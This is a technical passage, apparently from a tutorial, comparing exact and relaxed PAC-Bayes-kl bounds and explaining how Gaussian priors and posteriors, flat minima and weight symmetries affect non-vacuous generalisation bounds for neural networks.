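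In every row, the loss in percentage points grows with c over this range. The ratio of the relaxed bound to the exact one is largest in the top left corner, where it is 22. Bounds for neural networks tend to fall in the upper right part of the table, because training drives q towards zero while the KL divergence stays large. With q = 0, the loss peaks at about 13.5 percentage points, near c = 0.18. In the running example, the loss is 8.4 points.

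A square-root bound can be looser than a better bound for reasons other than Pinsker's inequality. In one of Langford's examples, a classifier makes 38 errors on 100 test examples. With a total failure probability of 10 per cent, the square-root formula puts the true error between 0.26 and 0.50, and an exact binomial calculation puts it between 0.30 and 0.47. The kl inverse also gives an upper limit of 0.50, so Pinsker's inequality loses almost nothing at that end. The exact upper limit is lower because it uses the binomial probabilities themselves instead of bounding them by exp(−m·kl). Pinsker's inequality loses much more if the classifier makes no errors, when the upper limit is 0.030 from the kl inverse and 0.122 from the square root.

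### The loss in training examples

The same loss looks more serious as a number of examples. Suppose that the numerator of c is 5,171 nats, as in the running example (5,144 of KL divergence plus the logarithmic terms), that the training error is zero, and that someone wants to certify a true error of at most 5 per cent. The exact inverse requires 1 − e^(−c) ≤ 0.05, so c can be as large as 0.0513, and

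5,171 / 0.0513 ≈ 101,000 examples

are enough. The relaxed bound requires √(c/2) ≤ 0.05, so c can be at most 0.005, and the number of examples rises to 1.03 million. For a small target error ε the ratio of the two sample sizes is roughly 1/(2ε). To certify 1 per cent, the exact inverse needs about 515,000 examples and the square root about 26 million.

A non-zero training error reduces the difference but doesn't remove it. With q = 0.028, a bound of 10 per cent requires 132,000 training examples with the exact inverse and 499,000 with the square root. The exact inverse gives a bound of 16.1 per cent with MNIST's 55,000 training images, and the square root would require about 146,000 images to give the same bound. The choice hardly matters near q = 1/2. When the training error is 50 per cent, a bound of 55 per cent requires half a per cent more data with the square root.

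These calculations hold the numerator fixed while m changes, but in practice the KL divergence of a trained posterior would change with the amount of data. The calculations therefore measure how much the relaxation loosens the bound and don't predict how many examples a new experiment would need.

### Reasons to keep the square root

Seldin's textbook still teaches Pinsker's inequality as a relaxation of the kl bound, alongside a refined version that is tighter for small errors. One reason to use Pinsker's inequality is that it gives an explicit formula. McAllester, for example, differentiated the square-root bound to find the best posterior over a finite set of classifiers. The result is a Gibbs distribution, which multiplies the prior probability of each classifier h by exp(−β·ê(h)) and rescales the products to sum to one. The derivation also gives an equation for β, but it can have several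 solutions, and some may not minimise the bound.

An explicit formula is convenient for training by gradient descent but no longer essential, because the exact inverse can be differentiated even though it has no simple formula. If p is the inverse at (q, c), differentiating kl(q||p) = c shows that p rises with c at the rate p(1−p)/(p−q). García-Pérez and colleagues use gradients of this kind to train networks on the exact bound.

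The relaxed bound, a training error plus a complexity penalty, also has practical advantages for training. Dziugaite and Roy train with the logistic loss, a differentiable substitute for the 0-1 loss. It can exceed 1, and kl(q||p) is undefined for q above 1, while the square-root formula accepts any value. They also cannot compute the average loss over all weights under Q, so at each step they draw one set of weights at random. Because the relaxed bound adds the loss to the penalty, the gradient from that draw is correct on average. The exact inverse is nonlinear in q, so a noisy estimate of q would generally bias its gradient.

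The two bounds also have very different slopes at large c. With q = 0, the exact inverse rises with c at the rate e^(−c), and the square root at the rate 1/(2√(2c)). At c = 10 these rates are 0.00005 and 0.11, so an optimiser minimising the exact bound from there has almost no gradient for reducing the KL divergence. This can happen in practice. By a rough calculation from the starting variances that Dziugaite and Roy describe, the KL divergence of their 600-unit network is about two million nats before they optimise the bound. That makes c about 37, where the slope of the exact inverse is about 10⁻¹⁶ and that of the square root is still 0.06.

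Dziugaite and Roy also make this argument, but they put the slope of the inverse at exactly zero whenever q + √(c/2) exceeds 1. That is true of their numerical method, which returns 1 in such cases, but the exact inverse keeps rising and stays below 1 for any q below 1 and any finite c. A bound computed from the exact inverse can therefore be below 1 and still be uninformative. When they trained the same architecture on random labels, the square-root term alone was 1.352, so the relaxed bound is vacuous. The exact inverse for that network, whose stochastic version has a training error of 0.112, is about 0.989, which is formally non-vacuous but much worse than the 0.5 error of random guessing.

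At the end of training, the two bounds may have similar slopes in c even though their values are not similar. In the running example, the exact bound rises by 1.02 per unit of c and the relaxed bound by 1.15. The slopes in the training error differ more, with the exact bound rising by 1.93 per unit and the relaxed bound by 1. Relative to the training error, the relaxed bound therefore gives complexity more than twice the weight that the exact bound does, which can pull the posterior closer to the prior than is ideal.

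### Training on one bound and reporting the other

None of these reasons applies once training is over. The posterior is then fixed, so q and c are two numbers, and Newton's method finds the exact inverse in a few steps. The PAC-Bayes-kl bound covers every Q, including one trained on a different objective. Whenever it holds, both the exact and the relaxed limits on e(Q) are correct, so we can report the exact limit, which is smaller, without increasing δ.

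The square root can therefore be used in the training objective, but the reported bound should be computed with the exact kl inverse. For their networks trained on true labels, Dziugaite and Roy minimise a square-root objective and then compute the bound with the inverse.

A reader can often make the same correction to a published result without access to the network or the data. If a paper reports a training error q and a bound b derived from the PAC-Bayes-kl theorem by Pinsker's inequality, then c = 2(b−q)², and the reader can compute the exact inverse from q and c. For example, a training error of 0.028 and a relaxed bound of 0.245 give c = 0.0942, and hence a bound of about 0.161.

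## Choosing among tighter closed-form relaxations

The Pinsker relaxation is loose for small errors because its proof replaces p(1−p) with 1/4. A better estimate of that factor often still gives an explicit formula for the bound. Several such formulas have been published. They look alike but can differ by many percentage points, and none is the smallest for every training error q and complexity term c.

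### Refined Pinsker inequality

The derivative of kl(q||p) with respect to p is (p−q)/(p(1−p)). For p above q, let M be the largest value of t(1−t) for t between q and p. The slope at each such t is then at least (t−q)/M, and integrating from q to p gives

kl(q||p) ≥ (p−q)² / (2M).

*Explore First, Exploit Next* (2016), a paper on repeated choices between slot machines with unknown payoffs, proves this local version of Pinsker's inequality. Any upper limit on M can replace M. The limit 1/4 gives Pinsker's inequality again. Since t(1−t) ≤ t ≤ p, another limit is p itself, which gives the refined Pinsker inequality:

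kl(q||p) ≥ (p−q)² / (2p), for p above q.

It can fail for p below q, but an upper bound on the true error only involves p above q. If kl(q||p) ≤ c, then (p−q)² ≤ 2pc, which we can rewrite as

p² − 2(q+c)p + q² ≤ 0.

The larger root of this quadratic is the new bound:

e(Q) ≤ q + c + √(2qc + c²).

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues call it the PAC-Bayes-quadratic bound and trace it to a 2019 preprint by two of them and a third author. They write it in the equivalent form (√(q + c/2) + √(c/2))². In the running example (q = 0.028, c = 0.0940) it gives 0.241, which is only slightly tighter than the 0.245 from the plain square root and still well above the 0.161 from the exact inverse.

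The gain is small because the bound is close to 1/4. The refined inequality has 2p in the denominator where Pinsker's has 1/2, so it is stronger exactly when p is below 1/4. The quadratic bound is therefore smaller than the plain square-root bound when the quadratic bound is below 1/4, equal to it at 1/4, and larger above 1/4. For q < 1/4, the quadratic bound is below 1/4 exactly when c < 2(1/4 − q)². At q = 0.028 this threshold is c = 0.0986, just above the example's 0.0940.

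García-Pérez and colleagues state this condition for the true error, but it has to hold for the computed bound. With q = 0.05 and c = 0.1, the true error may well be 5 per cent, yet the quadratic bound is 0.291, looser than the plain square-root bound of 0.274.

### The λ form

Thiemann, Igel and colleagues (2016), in *A Strongly Quasiconvex PAC-Bayesian Bound*, start from the same inequality, p − q ≤ √(2pc), but remove the square root instead of solving for p. For any λ > 0, the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means gives

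√(2pc) ≤ λp/2 + c/λ.

Moving λp/2 to the left and dividing by 1 − λ/2, which is positive for λ below 2, yields the PAC-Bayes-λ bound:

e(Q) ≤ q/(1 − λ/2) + c/(λ(1 − λ/2)), for 0 < λ < 2.

The best λ is 2/(√(2q/c + 1) + 1), and it gives exactly the quadratic bound. Let p* be the quadratic bound, so that p* − q = √(2p*c). The λ form relaxes the inequality that p* satisfies with equality, so no λ can give less than p*. At λ = √(2c/p*), the two means are equal and the λ form gives p*. In the example, the best λ is 0.884 and the bound is again 0.241. Even the crude choice λ = 1, which turns the bound into 2(q + c), gives 0.244.

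The λ form is useful for optimisation because, for a fixed λ, it is a weighted sum of the training error and the KL divergence, and so is convex in the posterior Q. The bound from the exact inverse is not. The best Q for a given λ is a Gibbs distribution, as in McAllester's derivation, with λm in place of β. Thiemann and colleagues alternate between finding this Q and finding the best λ, and neither step can raise the bound. The bound is not jointly convex in Q and λ, so the procedure may stop at a local minimum, but they give conditions under which it reaches the global minimum. Their theorem holds for all λ simultaneously, so choosing λ from the data does not require a smaller δ.

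### Separating q from c

At q = 0 the quadratic bound is 2c, about twice the exact value of 1 − e^(−c) when c is small. An older formula, published by Ilya Tolstikhin and Yevgeny Seldin in 2013, has the same fault:

e(Q) ≤ q + 2c + √(2qc).

The quadratic bound is never larger than the 2013 formula, because √(x+y) is at most √x + √y. García-Pérez and colleagues note that two surveys describe the 2013 formula as an improvement on the plain square root, but they object that whether it is better depends heavily on q and c. At q = 0.028, it improves on the square root only when c is below about 0.055. In the running example it gives 0.289, the worst value of the formulas compared here.

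One of the two c's is unnecessary:

e(Q) ≤ q + c + √(2qc).

This bound appears as a theorem in *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2023), although García-Pérez and colleagues presented it as new in 2025. It is never larger than the quadratic bound, because it lacks the c² term under the root. In the example it gives 0.195, five percentage points below the plain square-root bound.

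García-Pérez and colleagues have a short proof. For q > 0 and p ≥ q, they show that

kl(q||p) ≥ p − √(2qp − q²).

Both sides are zero at p = q. The derivative of the left-hand side minus that of the right-hand side is

(1−q)/(1−p) − q/p − 1 + q/√(2qp − q²).

The first fraction is at least 1 because p ≥ q. The square root is at most p because p² − 2qp + q² = (p − q)² ≥ 0, so the last fraction is at least q/p. The sum is therefore at least 1 − q/p − 1 + q/p = 0, which proves the inequality.

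To solve p − √(2qp − q²) ≤ c for p, let x = (p−q)/q. The left-hand side becomes q(1 + x − √(1+2x)). Seldin uses the function in parentheses to prove Bernstein's inequality and gives its inverse as y + √(2y). Hence x ≤ c/q + √(2c/q), and multiplying by q gives p − q ≤ c + √(2qc).

Dropping the square root as well, which leaves the training error plus the complexity term, q + c, does not give a valid bound in general. In the example, q + c is 0.122, while the exact inverse is 0.161. The divergence kl(0.028||0.122) is only 0.058, which is less than c, so the theorem also allows true errors above 0.122, up to 0.161. The sum is valid at q = 0, where the exact inverse, 1 − e^(−c), is at most c, but at q = 0.028 it is too small for every positive c up to about 0.33. The term √(2qc) accounts for the random variation of the training error, which no longer vanishes when the true error is above zero.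 Doubling the sum, as the λ form does at λ = 1, always gives a valid bound.

### Using the variance more fully

The other bound that García-Pérez and colleagues introduced in 2025 is the quadratic bound with c(1−q) in place of c:

e(Q) ≤ q + c(1−q) + √(2qc(1−q) + c²(1−q)²).

This bound comes from kl(q||p) ≥ (p−q)²/(2p(1−q)), which they prove by comparing derivatives. The inequality also follows from the local version of Pinsker's inequality, because for t between q and p, t is at most p and 1−t is at most 1−q, so M is at most p(1−q). The new factor, 1−q, makes the bound smaller than the quadratic one whenever q and c are positive. But with a training error of 2.8 per cent, 1−q is 0.972, and the bound only falls from 0.241 to 0.235.

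For p up to 1/2 there is no need to estimate M, because t(1−t) increases up to that point and M is exactly p(1−p). *Phase Transitions in Bandits with Switching Constraints* (2019) states the resulting inequality, kl(q||p) ≥ (p−q)²/(2p(1−p)), and remarks that versions of Pinsker's inequality that hold for all pairs of p and q must be much looser. Solving for p again requires only the quadratic formula:

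e(Q) ≤ ( q + c + √(c² + 2cq(1−q)) ) / (1 + 2c), if this value is at most 1/2.

The result is 0.202 in the example. When this formula applies, it is never larger than the plain square root, the quadratic bound or the version with 1−q, because p(1−p) is at most 1/4 and at most p(1−q). The condition is needed because p(1−p) decreases above p = 1/2 and can be smaller than M there. At q = 0 and c = 2, the formula would give 0.80, which is below the exact inverse of 0.865.

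### Catoni's bounds

The bounds so far replace the binary divergence with something simpler in p. Olivier Catoni's bounds, published in 2007, replace it with something simpler in q. As a function of q, kl(q||p) is convex, so it equals the highest of its tangent lines at each point. The tangent with slope −a is

−aq − ln( 1 − p(1 − e^(−a)) ).

Requiring only that this one line is at most c, and solving for p, gives

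e(Q) ≤ (1 − e^(−aq−c)) / (1 − e^(−a)), for a > 0.

This is the expression that the section on numerical inversion minimised over a. The minimum equals the kl inverse, and Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, give a short proof. For p ≥ q, the divergence is at most c exactly when every tangent with a > 0 is at most c. The largest p that satisfies all these conditions is therefore the smallest of Catoni's bounds. If r is the kl inverse, the best a is the slope of the tangent that touches the curve at q when p = r, without its minus sign:

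a = ln( r(1−q) / (q(1−r)) ).

In the example, r = 0.161 gives a = 1.896, and substituting this into Catoni's formula returns 0.161.

The best a is easier to find than Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues suggest. They call the search tedious because the bound is not convex in a. However, for any level t below 1, the values of a for which the bound is at most t form an interval, since each tangent's value at q is concave in a. The bound therefore falls to its minimum and then rises as a increases, so a standard one-dimensional search will find the minimum.

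Catoni's own theorem fixes a before anyone sees the data, which allows its complexity term to contain ln(1/δ) instead of ln(2√m/δ). Choosing the best a from the data while keeping the smaller logarithm would give the kl inverse without the ln(2√m) term, but Foong and colleagues call this "illegal" without a union bound over the candidate values of a. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues show that a can be chosen after seeing the data if c contains ln(2√m/δ), because every one of these bounds then follows from the PAC-Bayes-kl bound.

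For MNIST's 55,000 images, the smaller logarithm would reduce c by only 0.0001, while a poor guess for a would raise the bound by far more. In the running example, a = 0.5 gives 0.260 and a = 5 gives 0.210. The smaller logarithm matters more for small data sets. One of Foong and colleagues' illustrations has 30 examples, a training error of 2 per cent, a KL divergence of 1 nat and δ = 0.1. Catoni's bound with the best a, about 2.24, is 0.161, while the kl inverse with the full logarithm is 0.232. The lower figure is valid only if the user chose that a in advance. Foong and colleagues also construct a random mixture of two situations in which the PAC-Bayes-kl bound is better on average than Catoni's bound with any fixed a.

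Catoni's formula also shows how some of the other relaxations are related. Since 1 − e^(−x) is at most x, we can replace its numerator with aq + c:

e(Q) ≤ (aq + c) / (1 − e^(−a)).

Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues derive this bound in different notation. Its minimum over a is 0.173 in the example. Like the λ form, it is a weighted sum of q and c for fixed a. Replacing its denominator with the smaller a(1 − a/2) gives the λ form with λ = a. The λ form is therefore a Catoni bound loosened twice, and the two steps raise the bound by eight percentage points in the example. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues also obtain q + c + √(2qc) from the bound in a by replacing a logarithm with an algebraic upper bound, which gives an explicit formula for the best parameter.

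### Which formula to use

The table lists the bounds for the running example, for a case where q and c are both small, and for a larger training error.

| Bound | q = 0.028, c = 0.094 | q = 0.01, c = 0.01 | q = 0.2, c = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inverse, or Catoni with the best a | 0.161 | 0.031 | 0.410 |
| (aq + c)/(1 − e^(−a)) with the best a | 0.173 | 0.031 | 0.472 |
| q + c + √(2qc) | 0.195 | 0.034 | 0.500 |
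| Formula from p(1−p) | 0.202 | 0.037 | 0.421 |
| Quadratic with c(1−q) | 0.235 | 0.037 | 0.476 |
| Quadratic, or λ form with the best λ | 0.241 | 0.037 | 0.524 |
| Plain square root | 0.245 | 0.081 | 0.424 |
| Tolstikhin and Seldin | 0.289 | 0.044 | 0.600 |

The last column shows that a refinement designed for small errors can be much worse than plain Pinsker when errors are larger. Lamb and colleagues found the same in practice when they compared several bounds for language models that classify text as safe or unsafe. On average, the square-root bounds were looser than the optimised Catoni bound by about 0.015, and the λ and quadratic bounds by about 0.069. The quadratic bound exceeds the plain square-root bound only at values above 1/4, so at least some of their bounds must have been above 1/4.

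All the bounds in the table follow from the same PAC-Bayes-kl inequality, so a user may report the smallest of them, which is always the exact inverse. If an explicit formula without a free parameter is needed, the smallest of those discussed here is:

- **For q = 0:** 1 − e^(−c), which is exact.
- **For q below about 0.043 and moderate c:** q + c + √(2qc). "Moderate" means c between about 0.0003 and 0.30 at q = 0.01, between 0.005 and 0.16 at q = 0.028, and between 0.02 and 0.08 at q = 0.04.
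- **For other q below 1/2:** the formula from p(1−p) if its value is at most 1/2, and otherwise the plain square root.
- **For q of 1/2 or more:** q + √(2q(1−q)c). For smaller q this is only an approximation, but here M equals q(1−q), so it is a valid bound.

García-Pérez and colleagues map which formula is tightest for different values of q and c, but they leave out the one from p(1−p). On their map, the plain square root is tightest over the largest area, q + c + √(2qc) is tightest when both q and c are small, and the version with 1−q is tightest for large q. Someone who wants to remember only two formulas can use q + c + √(2qc) when 2√q + √(2c) is below 1, and the plain square root otherwise. In the running example that sum is 0.77, so q + c + √(2qc) is the one to use.

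## Choosing the Gaussian prior and posterior over the weights

To bound a network's error, the user has to choose P and Q so that KL(Q||P) is small and easy to compute while the stochastic network still classifies well. Dziugaite and Roy choose Gaussians for both. Their prior P has mean w₀ and the same variance λ for every weight. Their posterior Q has mean w and a separate variance s for each weight, with independent noise across weights.

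Ordinary training by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) produces a single weight vector, and a Q concentrated on that vector has infinite divergence from any Gaussian prior. Adding a little noise makes the divergence finite but enormous. Once the noise is much narrower than the prior, every tenfold reduction in its standard deviation adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, per weight to the divergence. For the 471,000 weights of the 600-unit network, that is 1.1 million nats, while a useful bound needs a total well below m = 55,000. Q therefore has to cover a wide region of weights, and nearly all the networks in that region must classify the training data well.

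### Flat minima and description length

Dziugaite and Roy start from the hypothesis that SGD can reach a good weight vector only when the weights in a fairly large region around it perform almost equally well. Researchers call such a region a flat minimum. If this hypothesis is true, the posterior Q can be wide without raising the training error much, and its KL divergence from the prior can be small.

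In 1997 Hochreiter and Schmidhuber explained the advantage of flat minima by the shorter description of their weights. Writing down a network's weights takes only a few digits at a flat minimum but many at a sharp one, where small rounding errors would spoil the predictions. Hinton and van Camp had already made a similar argument precise in 1993, in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*.

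They imagine a sender who knows the inputs and the correct outputs of the training cases, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender transmits a network's weights, followed by the corrections that turn its predictions into the correct outputs. For each weight, the two have agreed on a prior P, and training has given the sender a posterior Q. The transmission then works as follows:

1. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value x from Q, rounded to a very fine tolerance t.
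2. Coding x with the prior costs −ln t − ln P(x) nats.
3. The receiver reconstructs the correct outputs, runs the same learning algorithm and so recovers Q.
4. Knowing both Q and x, the receiver can work out the random bits that the sender used. These are worth −ln t − ln Q(x) nats, and they count as a refund because the receiver has obtained them as well.

The tolerance cancels, so the net description length is ln(Q(x)/P(x)), and its average over Q is KL(Q||P). A noisy weight therefore has a short net description even though each value drawn from its distribution is precise.

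Hinton and van Camp tested the idea on 105 training cases, using a network of 521 weights to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules. Without a penalty on the weights, the network's squared error on new cases was 0.967 times the error from guessing the mean. The description-length penalty reduced this ratio to 0.286, compared with 0.317 for the best ordinary weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights. But the shortest description they found was of a useless network that always predicted roughly the mean. They called this "a serious embarrassment" for the principle or for their way of coding the weights. They did not compute bounds on the true error.

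### Langford and Caruana's two-unit networks

Langford and Caruana, in *(Not) Bounding the True Error* (2001), combined noisy weights with the PAC-Bayes-kl bound. Their networks had two hidden units. One learning problem was synthetic, with 100 training cases and 25 inputs, of which only one carried information about the label. The other used 200 cases from ADULT, a standard data set of census records. Their method takes a trained network and adds noise afterwards:

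1. For each weight in turn, search for the noise variance that lowers the training accuracy by a fixed amount (5 percentage points on the synthetic problem, 1 on ADULT), while all other weights stay fixed.
2. Noise in all the weights at once usually does more damage than this, so multiply all the variances by a common factor that brings the loss of accuracy back to the chosen amount.
3. Estimate the training error of the resulting stochastic network by drawing weights from it repeatedly, and allow for the sampling error.

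Dziugaite and Roy used a Gaussian prior with mean zero and a single variance, which a union bound allowed them to choose after training. Their bounds were non-vacuous and two to three orders of magnitude lower than the best bound for deterministic networks. They point out that this comparison is not quite fair, since the kl bound can never exceed 1. On the synthetic problem, however, the numerator of the complexity term also stayed well below 100, the number of training cases.

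The stochastic networks lost little accuracy on new data. On ADULT, their true error was typically about half a percentage point higher than the original network's. The bound weakly indicated when to stop training. It was lowest after about 12,000 presentations of training examples on both problems, while the true error was lowest after about 6,000 on the synthetic problem and 18,000 on ADULT.

The search over single weights fails in large networks. As Dziugaite and Roy explain, a single weight among hundreds of thousands often has a negligible effect on the training error, so the search finds either no variance that raises the error by the required amount or only an enormous one. The search also does not account for pairs of units that can compensate for each other, where the network tolerates noise in either unit but not in both. Multiplying all the variances by the common factor in step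 2 does not help, because it leaves the ratios between them wrong. Dziugaite and Roy instead adjust all means and variances together by gradient descent on the relaxed bound.

### The divergence of a single weight

Because the weights are independent under both distributions, KL(Q||P) is a sum with one term per weight. For a weight with posterior mean w and variance s, and prior mean w₀ and variance λ, the logarithm of Q(x)/P(x) is

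½ ln(λ/s) − (x−w)²/(2s) + (x−w₀)²/(2λ).

Under Q, the average of (x−w)² is s, and the average of (x−w₀)² is s + (w−w₀)². The divergence is therefore

½ ( s/λ − 1 + (w−w₀)²/λ + ln(λ/s) ).

The term (w−w₀)²/(2λ) is the contribution to the KL divergence from moving the mean, and the remaining terms come from changing the variance. Their sum is zero at s = λ and positive otherwise, so noise wider than the prior also increases the KL divergence.

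A prior variance of λ = 0.0025 corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.05 and is close to the value at which Dziugaite and Roy start their optimisation. Suppose that a weight starts at w₀ = 0.03, and that after training its posterior has a mean of 0.08 and a standard deviation of 0.04, so that s = 0.0016. The mean has moved by one prior standard deviation, which adds 0.5 nats to the KL divergence. The change in variance adds ½(0.64 − 1 + 0.446) = 0.043 nats, for a total of 0.543. If the weight had to be specified more precisely, with a posterior standard deviation of 0.005, the variance term would rise to 1.81 nats, and at 0.0005 it would be 4.11.

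Dziugaite and Roy's 600-unit network has a divergence of 5,144 nats, or 0.011 nats per weight on average. A divergence of 0.011 nats corresponds to shifting a weight's mean by only 0.15 prior standard deviations with the variance unchanged, or to reducing its standard deviation by about 10 per cent with the mean unchanged. Some weights may have a much larger divergence than the average, but the great majority have to stay very close to the prior.

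Independent noise restricts the posterior. If the network's output depends only on the sum of two weights, large changes to them leave the output the same as long as the changes are equal and opposite. Independent noise also changes the sum, so it has to be small. Dziugaite and Roy mention that a better posterior could tighten the bound where groups of weights are strongly dependent. A full covariance matrix would capture this dependence, but for 471,000 weights it has about 111 billion distinct entries.

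### Choosing the prior variance after seeing the data

For a given posterior, the divergence is smallest when λ equals the average of s + (w−w₀)² over all weights. That average is known only after training, and a wrong guess can make the divergence much larger. With 471,000 weights, doubling λ from its best value adds about 45,000 nats, and halving it adds about 72,000.

Hinton and van Camp also fitted their prior to the data, and ignored the small cost of telling the receiver its parameters. A valid PAC-Bayes bound has to include this cost. Dziugaite and Roy follow Langford and Caruana and restrict λ to a grid fixed in advance:

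λ = λ_max·e^(−j/b), for j = 1, 2, 3, …,

with λ_max = 0.1 and b = 100, so that neighbouring values differ by 1 per cent. Each j has its own prior, and they apply the PAC-Bayes theorem to it with failure probability 6δ/(π²j²). (The δ is missing from this expression in their text but present in their final formula.) Since the sum of 1/j² over all j is π²/6, these probabilities add up to δ. By the union bound, all the inequalities hold together with probability at least 1−δ, and the user may pick any j after seeing the data.

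In the complexity term, ln(m/δ) becomes

ln(m/δ) + ln(π²/6) + 2 ln j, where j = b·ln(λ_max/λ).

At their starting value of λ = e^(−6), j is about 370, and the two extra terms are 0.5 and 11.8 nats. Together they add 12.3 nats, which raises c by 0.0002 and the error bound by about 0.02 percentage points. The total hardly depends on the final value of λ, since even λ = 10⁻⁶ would give only 14.6 nats.

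Dziugaite and Roy let λ vary continuously during training, then round it up or down to the grid, whichever gives the better bound. If λ was at its best value, rounding adds at most about 3 nats for the 600-unit network. A grid ten times finer would remove most of this increase but add 4.6 nats through the union bound.

The same method could give each layer its own prior variance, with a penalty of about 12 nats per layer. It could not give each weight its own variance, because the penalty would then be several million nats. For the same reason, it could not fit the prior mean to the data weight by weight, so the mean has to be chosen another way.

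### Centring the prior at the initial weights

Dziugaite and Roy set the prior mean w₀ to the random weights from which SGD started, and report that this gave much better bounds than a mean of zero. Langford and Caruana had used zero, which is the obvious choice because nothing in the architecture favours positive weights over negative ones, or one hidden unit over another.

The formula for a single weight gives the size of the effect. Dziugaite and Roy draw the initial weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation 0.04, cut off at ±0.08, so the average squared weight is about 0.00124. If training left the weights unchanged, the means would add nothing to the divergence from a prior centred at the initial weights. With the prior centred at zero and λ = 0.0025, they would add 0.25 nats per weight, or 117,000 nats in total, more than twenty times the 5,144 nats that Dziugaite and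 Roy obtained. A larger λ would reduce this contribution but increase the rest of the divergence unless the noise also became wider. To get down to 5,144 nats, even with the best λ, the noise would need a standard deviation of about 0.24, nearly seven times the size of a typical weight. The divergence from a prior centred at zero is this large because it includes the random initial values of the weights, although they contain no information about the training data.

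The theorem allows this centre because the initial weights, though random, do not depend on the training data. Rivasplata, Tankasali and Szepesvari (2019) also chose it in *PAC-Bayes with Backprop*, because others had observed that many weights of a trained network can be reset to their initial values with little effect on its predictions. Anyone who tries several initialisations and reports the best bound must add a penalty to the KL divergence, but for 100 attempts it is only ln 100, or about 4.6 nats.

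In *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, Pitas (2019) tested how much the choice of the prior's mean affects the bound. When the prior and posterior have the same variance λ, the divergence is the squared distance between their means divided by 2λ. For networks with two hidden layers of 300 units on MNIST, moving the prior's mean from zero to the initial weights was the main step that made the bounds non-vacuous. Optimising a separate variance for each weight then improved the bounds little or not at all. On CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small colour photographs, every bound was vacuous with either choice of prior mean.

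This result casts doubt on the idea that the bounds depend on the detailed shape of a flat region, but it does not show that Dziugaite and Roy's optimisation was unnecessary. Pitas held the posterior means at the trained weights to measure the flatness of that minimum, while Dziugaite and Roy also moved the means and say they needed to do so to get such tight bounds. Pitas's own analysis also suggests that the optimisation of the variances had not converged properly.

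*On the role of data in PAC-Bayes bounds* (2020) shows that, for a fixed λ, the prior mean that minimises the expected divergence is the average of the trained weights over possible training sets. The initial weights are not ideal, but they serve as a stand-in for this average when the prior mean is chosen without data. Some later methods set aside part of the data to estimate the average better.

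### Permuting hidden units

Many weight vectors compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output. A layer of 600 units has 600! orderings, a number with 1,409 digits. The error of a stochastic network depends only on the functions it computes, so the bound could compare Q and P as distributions over functions. The KL divergence between those distributions is never larger than KL(Q||P), but Dziugaite and Roy know of no practical way to approximate it.

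They consider a partial remedy. Let S be the set of all permutations of the hidden units, and let Q^S be the equal mixture of all permuted copies of Q. The mixture has the same training and true error as Q. If P is unchanged by every permutation in S, as a Gaussian centred at zero with a single variance is, then

KL(Q^S||P) = KL(Q||P) − KL(Q||Q^S).

To see this, split ln(Q/P) into ln(Q/Q^S) + ln(Q^S/P) and average over Q. The first term becomes KL(Q||Q^S). The second term has the same value for every ordering of the units, so its average over Q equals its average over Q^S, which is KL(Q^S||P). Dziugaite and Roy state the lemma for any finite set of symmetries, but the proof works only if the set is closed under composition and inverses. If the set contained only a single swap, Q^S would be Q with two units relabeled, and KL(Q^S||P) would equal KL(Q||P).

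The saving, KL(Q||Q^S), is at most ln|S|, because Q has weight 1/|S| in the mixture Q^S, so the density of Q^S is at least 1/|S| times that of Q. Mixing over a thousand symmetries saves at most 6.9 nats. Mixing over all permutations of 600 units could save up to ln(600!), or about 3,240 nats, but a mixture with that many components is intractable, and Dziugaite and Roy found no useful estimate of the saving.

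*PAC-Bayes Beyond Parameter Space* (Honavar, Keshri and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact equation for the waste. KL(Q||P) equals the divergence between the distributions over functions that Q and P induce, plus the average divergence between how Q and P spread probability over the weight vectors that compute the same function. The second term is the waste. For a layer of h hidden units, it is about ln(h!) if the prior treats all orderings of the units alike and the posterior is concentrated near one of them. It is zero if the prior and posterior spread probability over equivalent weight vectors in the same way.

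A prior centred at the initial weights is close to the second case, because random initialisation gives each hidden unit different weights. With a prior standard deviation of 0.05, swapping two units of the initial 600-unit network lowers the prior density by a factor of roughly e^780. Prior and posterior then both put practically all their probability on the same ordering of the units, so permutation symmetry loosens the bound very little. Dziugaite and Roy suggest that their true bounds might be substantially smaller if one could account for all symmetries. By this rough calculation, any large reduction would have to come from symmetries other than permutations.

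### Rescaling ReLU networks

Networks of rectified linear units also have a continuous symmetry. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number α, and dividing its outgoing weights by α, leaves the network's function unchanged. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues, 2017) used this symmetry to construct equivalent networks in arbitrarily sharper minima. Flatness in weight space therefore cannot by itself explain why a function predicts well. *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* (Wen, Li and Ma, 2023) found two-layer settings where flatness provably implies good predictions on new data, and others where some of the flattest networks predict badly.

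KL(Q||P) has the same weakness, since rescaled copies of one stochastic network can have very different divergences from a fixed Gaussian prior. The bound is valid for every copy, but it is looser for copies with a larger divergence. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) addresses the problem with a PAC-Bayes bound based on a measure of sharpness that does not change under reparametrisation.

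Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, keep the usual bound and search for the best scaling. Suppose that a hidden unit has one incoming weight of 0.4 and one outgoing weight of 0.1. Under a zero-mean prior with variance λ = 0.0025, the two means add (0.16 + 0.01)/0.005 = 34 nats to the KL divergence. Multiplying the incoming weight by α = ½ and dividing the outgoing weight by α makes both 0.2, which reduces this term to 16 nats. The noise term also changes, but only slightly if the noise is small. The user may choose α after seeing the data without a union bound, because the bound already covers every posterior Q, including the rescaled one.

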